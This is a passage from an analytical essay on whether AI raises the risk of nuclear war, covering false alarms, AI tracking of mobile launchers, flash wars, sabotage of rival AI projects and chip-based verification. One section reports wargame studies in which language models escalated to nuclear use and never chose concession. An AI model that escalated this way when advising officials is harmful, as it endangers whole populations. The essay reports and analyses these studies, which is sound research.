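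Survivorship also complicates the record of these alarms, because if one had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it. If 1,000 worlds each had five alarms, each carrying a 20% chance of catastrophe, and another 1,000 worlds had five alarms each carrying a 1% chance, about 328 of the first group and 951 of the second would survive. Historians in every surviving world would find five harmless alarms. Whether they can treat their own survival as evidence is disputed. If they began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely, they should now be about 74% confident in the lower one if survival counts as evidence, and still 50% confident if it doesn't.

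The details of each alarm are more informative than the fact that everyone survived, because they show which safeguards failed and which held. In 1979 and 1980, the computers failed but the satellites and radars did not. In 1983, a satellite system failed, but there were no missiles for the radars to detect. In 1995, a real rocket looked like an attack until radar crews could follow its course. Two independent kinds of sensor never reported the same false attack in these cases. This is the best evidence that more than luck was involved, but a second sensor protects a country only if its leaders wait for its report.

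## How AI in military systems bears on the question

Most military AI has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Armed forces use it for logistics, medicine and other support work, and in combat they use it mainly to find and strike targets faster. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and AI helped them sort through possible targets.

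These ordinary uses could still weaken deterrence. Software that finds a hidden launcher in Iran might also find a nuclear-armed one in Russia or China. Faster weapons could leave leaders less time to check whether an alarm is real, and automated forces might start fighting each other before anyone could intervene. Some of these dangers depend on a crisis more than others do.

Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that militaries are at such an early stage with AI that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability. Horowitz worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and co-wrote the survey experiments on automated nuclear threats. He thinks one can argue logically that AI either strengthens or weakens stability, and that much therefore depends on how plausible each step is.

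### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

States protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, as with missiles in underground silos, or by hiding them, as with submarines and truck-mounted launchers. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that the computer revolution was undermining both methods. More accurate missiles could destroy silos more reliably, and better sensors could find hidden weapons.

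AI could strengthen their argument about sensors, because it could help analyse the data that sensors collect. Horowitz describes drones that constantly watch mobile launchers while algorithms combine information from many sources quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. An attacker that could follow every launcher might try to destroy them all at once. In Ellsberg's terms, this ability would lower F, the expected loss from striking first.

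The attacker might not need nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to the roundtable that includes Horowitz's essay, raise the possibility that a state would expect its rival to hesitate before answering a conventional attack with a nuclear one, even if the rival's nuclear forces had been badly damaged.

Horowitz's main objection is that locating a launcher is much easier than destroying it. The attacker has to send the location to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there, while the launcher keeps moving. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres after five minutes, and about 1,250 square kilometres after half an hour. The attacker would therefore need weapons that were already close, or that could change course as new locations came in.

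A first strike would also have to destroy nearly every launcher. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, it would have only an 8% chance of destroying them all, so its leader would have to accept a 92% chance of some retaliation. If a single deception could defeat the whole tracking system, the attacker might instead have a 95% chance of destroying every launcher, and its leader would have to accept a 5% chance of facing all 50.

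The war with Iran offers recent evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones circling overhead could find and destroy them. The contest lasted for months, whereas a disarming nuclear strike would have to succeed almost immediately. The United States would also find it much harder to keep drones circling over Russia or China.

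Militaries now use AI to find small, moving targets, and a nuclear-armed truck is such a target. AI Frontiers cites the war as a reason to think that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear warfare, since nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. That reasoning applies to cities and silos, but not to these trucks.

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. An attacker could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect passing submarines. The US Navy has also worked on algorithms that might track submarines better than people can. Horowitz, citing the naval analyst Owen Cote among others, doubts that such methods will make the oceans transparent. Underwater drones are small and have little power, and communicating through seawater is difficult, so a drone that detected a submarine might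 be unable to report it in time. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors.

The research behind these doubts dates from 2016 to 2019, and AI has improved greatly since then. But many of the obstacles are physical, so better software alone would not remove them. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all advanced faster than most experts assume.

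Some of his objections are weaker when applied to a surprise attack in a calm year. He expects the enemy to be actively hiding its weapons, except in a bolt from the blue. In peacetime, many launchers are in their garrisons and many submarines are in port, where an attacker could find them without AI. AI would add most to an attack after the weapons had been dispersed, and states often disperse them because a crisis has begun. AI tracking therefore fits the threshold view fairly well as an aid to a deliberate first strike.

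A government that fears its weapons can be tracked can't wait for a crisis before acting, because it may need years to protect them. Trinkunas and Lin warn that it might prepare to launch on warning, let commanders in the field launch without further orders, or lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons. These steps would raise the risk of a mistaken launch even in years without a crisis.

The defending government could also try to fool the attacker's sensors. Trinkunas and Lin mention the protesters in Hong Kong who dazzled surveillance cameras with lasers in 2019, and suggest that similar tricks could make an attacker doubt its information. That doubt helps to prevent an attack. But the defender can't be sure that the tricks work, and this uncertainty may lead it to adopt a more dangerous posture.

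### Less time to decide

AI also helps to guide some of the weapons that could shorten a leader's time to respond. AI Frontiers focuses on boost-glide missiles, hypersonic weapons that launch on a rocket and then manoeuvre towards their target. They can avoid sensors until they are much closer to the target than ordinary long-range missiles, though they are not much faster. AI Frontiers estimates that they cut the time to verify an attack and choose a response from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

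This probably overstates the change. Satellites should still detect the launch from the heat of the rocket engine, and an American president already had only an estimated three to seven minutes to order retaliation in the Cold War. Losing confirmation by radar may be more serious. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed the false alarms largely because their satellites and radars had detected no missiles. An empty radar screen would be less reassuring if a missile might be gliding too low for radar to detect.

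Horowitz thinks AI could also give leaders more time by recognising a launch sooner. If a warning arrives 15 minutes before impact, and officers take six minutes to assess it, three to reach the leader and three to transmit an order, the leader has three minutes to decide. If a gliding missile delays the warning by five minutes, the leader has no time to decide. If software then cuts the assessment from six minutes to one, the leader has three minutes again.

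Those three minutes are as useful as before only if the software assesses warnings as well as the officers did. Horowitz points out that an algorithm for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulations, because there have been hardly any real attacks. An adversary might also feed it false data.

Automation bias could add to the danger. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

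A shortage of time to decide does no harm until something sets off an alarm, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 showed that an alarm can occur without a crisis. Leaders would have good reason to doubt an alarm when there is no crisis, but they might adopt procedures that leave them no chance to act on their doubts.

If AI helps one country's conventional forces move and strike much faster than another's, the slower side may fear losing a future war before its leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear might lead it to adopt launch on warning in peacetime.

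Horowitz sees reasons to expect more caution. Nuclear-armed states already allow for conventional defeat in their plans, militaries test their systems strictly, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. He argues much depends on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than the United States. If he is right, better tracking would increase the pressure to automate, because it would make states less confident that their weapons could survive.

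Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could relieve the pressure by giving up its silo-based missiles and relying on submarines and aircraft. It could then wait until nuclear weapons had exploded before retaliating.

### Automated forces that react to each other

A "flash war" would start if automated forces on two sides responded to each other faster than people could intervene. AI Frontiers uses the term differently, for a war that results from rushed human decisions. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 600 points in five minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Automated trading contributed to the fall, which nobody had planned.

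Suppose two rivals, A and B, have drones patrolling the same stretch of sea. A's drones respond to any hostile act with 90% of its force, so A's engineers expect incidents to die down. B's drones respond with 130%. Each full round of responses therefore multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. If a round takes four seconds, the fighting is about ten times as intense after a minute, when an officer may only just have noticed it. If B's drones had also been set to 90%, the fighting would have almost stopped by then.

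A collision or a software fault on an ordinary patrol could start a flash war without an existing crisis, provided that automated forces are operating close to each other and have permission to fire without human approval. The engineers on each side could test their own drones thoroughly and still miss the danger, because it depends on the settings of both sides' drones. AI Frontiers expects governments to hide what their military AI can do, so opposing systems will probably meet for the first time in a real confrontation.

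The strongest reason for doubt is that armed forces are not much like stock markets. Ships and aircraft take time to arrive, weapons run out, and commanders can limit what an automated system may attack. A fight between drones would also be far from nuclear war as long as people decided whether to use nuclear weapons. The most likely result in a calm year is a sudden crisis, in which two governments discover that their forces have been fighting and must decide what to do next. In terms of the identity, automated forces would mainly raise P(crisis), which still supports the independent-cause view.

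In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in a futures market helped stop the fall in prices, but nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a battle. Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments would share information about the systems they deploy. He expects it to work best in peacetime. Even then, a government might find it hard to convince a rival that a software fault had caused an attack.

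Putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles would create a more direct risk. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, though experts disagree about how close it is to deployment. A state might feel safer with weapons that rarely have to return to base, but they would also be on patrol when there was no political crisis, with nobody aboard to notice if something went wrong.

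### From a conventional clash to a nuclear one

If conventional forces did clash, AI might also affect whether the conflict became nuclear. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) builds on three causes of inadvertent escalation that the political scientist Barry Posen identified: the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another; the confusion of war; and offensive military doctrine.

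AI could worsen three sources of instability. One side might build an AI-guided conventional weapon for defence, and the other might see it as a threat to its own nuclear missiles. Faster operations would leave less time to correct the misunderstanding. A military that depends on digital information may also feel pressure to strike first, because it could lose its advantage if an enemy disabled its networks.

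Johnson limits his analysis to what happens during a conventional crisis or conflict, so it mostly concerns how likely a crisis is to lead to war. He also argues that technology affects war largely by changing what states believe about the balance of power. This effect is political, but those beliefs can also change when there is no crisis.

One of his examples could happen outside a crisis. A third party disguises the origin of a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system, and the victim wrongly concludes that a rival is preparing a first strike. Like a false alarm, the deception would be far more convincing during a confrontation.

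### Language models in simulated conflicts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight imaginary countries for a simulated fortnight. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and a neutral one with no conflict. Most of the models escalated even in the neutral scenario. Across the study, the models tended to build up their forces, although they could have disarmed, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons.

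Of these experiments, the neutral scenario comes closest to testing a period without a political crisis. Its results suggest that software in charge of several governments might start an arms race even then. But the countries still had different goals, so some rivalry may have remained even without an initial confrontation. The models tested are also long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models but placed them in crises from the start. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. The games covered seven scenarios, including a disputed alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

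Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action at the same time. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew this had happened.

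At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and escalation reached at least the threat of a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Strategic nuclear war, an all-out exchange, was rare. The table shows how often each model reached at least the level in each column, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
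|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars resulted from simulated accidents that made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when it was losing. When one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

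GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines fixed the turn on which the game would end, not how long a model had to think, so this result is not evidence about shorter decision times. A player about to lose for good had little reason to hold back. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

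Simulations can show how particular models respond to particular instructions. They can also reveal that a model that seems restrained in one situation is aggressive in another, which would matter to officials who used it for advice. But they can't show how often states would use nuclear weapons. In Payne's simulations, the instructions described one leader as tolerant of risk, the rules produced a winner, and the players had no real population to lose. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

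Human players may behave differently from language models even in the same exercise. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Because all of Payne's games began with a crisis, they provide no evidence about how often crises would start.

### Leaders, arms races and hype

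The AI Frontiers essay argues that experiments like Payne's draw attention to the wrong danger. It says his models reach for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, but his figure is the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The essay's main point is that no government will let an AI system decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The essay gives two technical reasons, the lack of real training data and the risk of enemy manipulation, which match Horowitz's doubts about warning algorithms. Its political reasons are stronger. Leaders are unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives, and democratic voters would probably punish any leader who tried. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military,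 none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

Horowitz is less sure about authoritarian governments. A ruler who distrusts his own officers might welcome machines that carry out his orders without fail. Both views could be right, since such a ruler could keep the decision for himself and automate everything that follows it. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand shows that leaders may accept considerable automation if they fear an attack would kill them before they could retaliate.

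AI Frontiers argues that military AI is dangerous because arms racing, miscalculation and speed could make people more likely to start a war. Its title places the responsibility on humans, but its argument about arms races implies that technology also contributes to insecurity in peacetime. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, 16% of the American total of 3,700. AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would tolerate having only 16% of a rival's AI capability, because leaders seem to think that falling behind would mean losing everything. On this view, a technical advance can frighten a rival government even when the two countries have no new dispute. In 2025, American commentators called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that had alarmed the United States in 1957.

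A rival's AI capability is also harder to assess than its warhead stockpile. American officials in the 1950s overestimated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles, even though these were physical objects that could be counted. Nobody can reliably tell from a rival's data centres how well its AI would perform in battle. Arms races have often ended without war, which is some reason not to assume that this uncertainty would lead to one. Insecurity without a political crisis may lead to more spending, a more dangerous posture or a preventive attack, and AI Frontiers does not establish which is most likely.

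Several contributors to the roundtable think hype can be destabilising before any crisis begins. Trinkunas and Lin write that it influences which weapons governments test and deploy. In his own essay, Herbert Lin argues that the American preference for technology over manpower sometimes leads the military to expect too much of new systems. The flaws in such a system are present every day it is in service.

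Horowitz describes how trust in a technology often changes over time. At first, people think it works better than it does. A military at this stage might rely on a poor warning algorithm, or take more risks because it believes AI surveillance gives it an advantage. After some disappointments, people may trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available, and a modern officer might similarly ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, people's trust should eventually match how well the technology works.

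Hype can also affect a rival. If one government boasts that its AI can track every mobile launcher, another may put its missiles on higher alert even if the claim is false, which would make an accident more likely. Exposing the exaggeration would help, but the government that made the claim has little reason to do so if it hopes to deter its rival.

Some specialists also see possible benefits. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Trinkunas and Lin are mostly worried about the near future, but they accept that AI could help leaders pick out the important information in a crisis. They also think the success of Ukraine's drones against a nuclear-armed enemy might persuade some states that they can defend themselves without nuclear weapons.

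The timing of deployment may matter more than the pace of research. Horowitz thinks slow progress would be fairly safe because militaries would judge the systems unready. He thinks fast progress might make them reliable sooner. He expects the greatest danger if enthusiasm leads militaries to deploy algorithms that still have serious safety problems. This could happen without a political crisis.

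## Whether a lead in advanced AI could provoke an attack before any crisis

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor because Iraq might have used it to make nuclear weapons. Some writers now expect governments to see a rival's AI data centres in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), argues that if a state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence first, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

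The argument is that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could quickly develop overwhelming weapons, and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. Its rivals would foresee this and would not trust it to hold back, so they would threaten to sabotage its project and would carry out the threat if they had to. Expecting this, no state would seek such a monopoly.

None of these steps starts from a political crisis. Rivals have to distrust each other, but a standing rivalry is enough for that. The crisis would begin when one government found out how far another had got, and the dispute would be over a research programme rather than territory. If the argument is sound, technology can turn a calm rivalry into a crisis, which is the independent-cause view.

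One part of the argument doesn't depend on rivalry. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, stresses that a state might lose control of the superintelligence it built. That would endanger its allies too, so they would also have reason to object, though they would presumably try persuasion long before sabotage.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

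In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could get far enough ahead. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

A lead that hardly matters at first could become large once a state starts a recursion. If a state starts one three months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast, it will have made 30 months of progress at the old speed by the time the rival starts.

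Progress in research takes time to become military power, however. If the leader needs two years to build factories and produce new weapons, its rival will have had its own recursion for 21 months by the time they are ready. The leader would gain most from weapons that need no factories, such as cyberweapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give further reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They suggest that a state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate the others, perhaps at level 30 when its rivals are at level 15. Rivals could also steal the leader's model. The paper places AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can stop the best-resourced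 state attackers. Recursive self-improvement also makes it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI, in which case the leading state gains no advantage.

These are good reasons to think a lead might not be decisive, but a rival government would have to rely on them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI companies themselves plan for a recursion, and that a state can't base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

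Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has discussed doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. Both men have an interest in making their companies' work sound important, but a foreign intelligence service that read these statements would have reason to pay attention.

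### Whether nuclear retaliation would still deter

James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack, doubts that AGI would cause the kind of decline that matters most. He makes his case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

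Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome can beat a stronger opponent, even if that opponent gains more wealth or better drones.

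To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or send its launchers to locations chosen by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence could predict.

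A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a bomb can be delivered without a missile. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and suggests that they could also bring in small nuclear devices. He admits that he would have no answer to an AI system that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though nuclear deterrence would then be only one of many problems.

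If Fearon is right, the first step of the argument for MAIM is much weaker, because a declining state with a secure arsenal has little reason to attack unless it expects the arsenal to stop protecting it.

But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that the danger depends on what the threatened government believes. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead to a preventive attack.

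A government needs more confidence that a rival's AI project will succeed to justify an attack that is more likely to start a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government would lose 100 if the rival's AI cancelled its deterrent and 150 in an all-out war. Suppose also that either a cyberattack or a missile strike would certainly stop the project, with a direct loss of 1. If the cyberattack has a 2% chance of leading to war, its expected loss is 1 + 0.02 × 150 = 4, so it is worthwhile if the government sees more than a 4% chance that the project would otherwise succeed. If the missile strike has a 20% chance of leading to war, its expected loss is 31, so the government would need to see more than a 31% chance.

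Fearon's reasoning might persuade a government that the chance was only 5%, which would rule out the missiles but not the cyberattack. His chapter is therefore a better argument against a preventive war over AI than against covert sabotage.

Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely. He sees more danger in reciprocal fear during an intense crisis, when better AI might make striking first more tempting. This is close to the threshold view. He also accepts that states might respond to a rival's AI with costly and risky changes to their nuclear forces, and they could make those changes when there is no crisis.

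### Seeing a rival's progress in time

Sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can tell when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an AI Frontiers essay, Arnold (2025) warns that a government may miss real progress until its rival is dominant, or may mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly.

A faster recursion makes both dangers worse. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time.

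Suppose a government gets a reliable picture of its rival's research every three months and needs another month to prepare an attack. In the worst case it responds after four months, which is soon enough to interrupt a recursion that lasts a year but too late for one that lasts six weeks. It could act on earlier signs, such as a large new data centre, but companies also build those for ordinary business, so it would attack more harmless projects.

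Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion itself as a "redline", a point at which rivals would resort to sabotage. The line is clear in principle, but a company could approach it gradually, as the AI systems that now assist its researchers take over more of the work. A rival that wants to act before the company crosses the line has to decide how large a share of the work is too much, and may find that share hard to measure from outside.

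They argue that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everybody would know if the power grid went down, whereas a recursion could start inside a building without any visible change.

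Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection on the AGI race, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger, because competitors skip precautions. A short race would leave less time for suspicion to build up, but also less time to check whether a suspicion was true, and competitors in a hurry have little reason to be transparent.

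### What an attacker would have to hit

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced AI projects are currently easy targets. Each needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Attackers could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage and cyberattacks would be enough. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had much effect. A leading project could also use many AI systems to find and fix its weak points. They think the situation would be dangerously unstable if only missiles still worked. One government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly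 believed its rival was training a secret system there.

Destroying a data centre also leaves intact the knowledge of how to build advanced AI. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware a project needs, and developers may eventually be able to spread the work over many small sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI development only temporarily.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to recent American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring now, because a second war began within months and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States, Russia and China. If sabotage of an AI project had similar results, the attacker would delay the project for a while, lose track of it and give its rival a reason to hide the next one.

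They also argue that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since the project is ruined either way. This is true for the attacker's purposes, but threats of retaliation will do little to prevent sabotage, because the saboteur may expect to remain anonymous. The victim could also guess wrong and retaliate against an innocent state.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, questions whether MAIM is a deterrent at all. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that halting a project voluntarily has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The state loses its programme either way, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack.

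Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to a state, carrying on costs it another 5, and stopping leaves it with nothing. If q is the chance that rivals will wreck the project, the state carries on as long as (1 − q) × 100 is more than 5, so it stops only if q is above 95%. If sabotage also inflicted a loss of 100 as punishment, as nuclear retaliation does, the state would stop once q was above 47.5%.

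Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Rivals can threaten to sabotage the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion, and tolerate safer ones. Suppose that, in the example, slower research that nobody sabotages is worth 60. The state then prefers the recursion only if (1 − q) × 100 − 5 is more than 60, so it gives up the recursion once q is above 35%. A much weaker threat is enough because the state would have to forgo the slower research to pursue the recursion.

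This is a good answer, but rivals will tolerate the slower research only if they are confident that it won't eventually lead to dominance too. Without that confidence, they would threaten the slower research as well, and the required chance of sabotage would return to 95%. MAIM would then work, if at all, by repeatedly wrecking projects, and two governments doing this to each other would probably not stay calm for long.

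The critics and the defenders also disagree about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can sabotage may cause panic. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making AI industries more resilient so that conflict over them becomes less likely. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war.

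Schelling's case for well-protected missiles may not support resilience for AI projects. Such missiles reassure a rival because their owner has less reason to use them first, but a well-protected AI project doesn't reassure a rival who fears that it will succeed. Protection makes an attack less likely to work, but it may also persuade a frightened government to attack before the protection is finished. Resilience is therefore most dangerous if a lead in AI would be decisive, which Hendrycks and his co-authors claim and Fearon denies.

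### Instability and bad judgement

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, considers a period in which AI takes over scientific research and technology changes very quickly. He first argues that uncertainty about how this would affect the risk of nuclear war is a reason for concern. Suppose it is equally plausible that such a period would multiply the yearly chance of nuclear war by ten or divide it by ten. If the chance is now 0.5%, it would become either 5% or 0.05%. The average is about 2.5%, five times the present risk.

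He then distinguishes two ways war could start. In the first, which he calls "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement remains that every side would want to keep. One state may be about to outmatch all the others and be unable to promise credibly that it won't disempower them. A state that is falling behind may then attack early, even before the feared technology exists. This is the commitment problem again, and it can arise without a crisis.

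In the second, a peaceful arrangement exists but leaders fail to reach it. They may misunderstand the new technology, hold out for a deal they wrongly think is fair, or refuse to share sovereignty out of national pride. Some leaders might also want war for themselves. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power would need his people's support less, and so would have less reason to avoid a war they opposed.

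Cotton-Barratt thinks bad judgement is the easier problem to reduce. He recommends explaining the situation to leaders early and working out agreements to share the power that AI brings as well as the wealth, because many governments value power for its own sake. He is wary of a temporary pause in AI development because progress might be more explosive afterwards, or some states might continue in secret. But he thinks a well-timed pause could help if governments used it to reach a common understanding.

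His distinction also clarifies the dispute over MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly fear fundamental instability, and they propose sabotage as a way to restore an arrangement every side can accept. Arnold's objection is about bad judgement. A threat of sabotage might be rational in principle and still lead to war because one side misread a data centre.

#### Whether states have to race

A state can't threaten others with a lead in AGI if it doesn't race for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interests. They list preventive war among five separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and add that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by exposing hidden weapons and shortening the time for decisions.

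They compare racing and restraint using the payoffs below, where higher numbers are better. They first set out the choice as advocates of racing see it. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone, because a lead might not be decisive.

| What a state does | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
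| Races, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Races, after both corrections | 3 | 1 |

If the figures used by advocates of racing are right, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. With the corrected figures, racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because racing is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. A state that sees even a 1% chance that its rival will race therefore does slightly better by racing. Mutual restraint would collapse as soon as either state suspected the other of racing, much as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races.

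The table leaves out Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that cooperation brings its own benefits, such as shared safety research. If these benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to race. Their case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether states can cooperate.

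They think threats of sabotage and a race could both lead to nuclear escalation, and they say they cannot determine which carries the greater risk.

### Reassuring a rival with chips

If governments fear a rival's lead because nobody can trust the rival's promises, they could try to make those promises verifiable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small security processor to advanced AI chips. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or limit what the chip could do in future. Such limits would play a similar role to inspectors at an enrichment plant.

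The first difficulty is that states that don't trust each other would all have to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build a protective casing, one inside the other, so that neither had to rely on its rival's work.

Inspectors would also need to catch tampering during manufacture. If they examined a random one in every 1,000 chips, and 1,000 chips had been altered, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 5,000 altered chips the chance would be about 99%, but with 100 it would be under 10%. Checking at this rate would suit the main purpose fairly well, because a secret project to build a more powerful system would need many altered chips, although stealing an existing model might take only one.

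A state could avoid the system by stockpiling older chips or making new ones in secret, so Aarne and Petrie also propose a register of factories, chips and data centres. They expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations. If better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a dangerous project needs, governments will have to keep tightening the limits.

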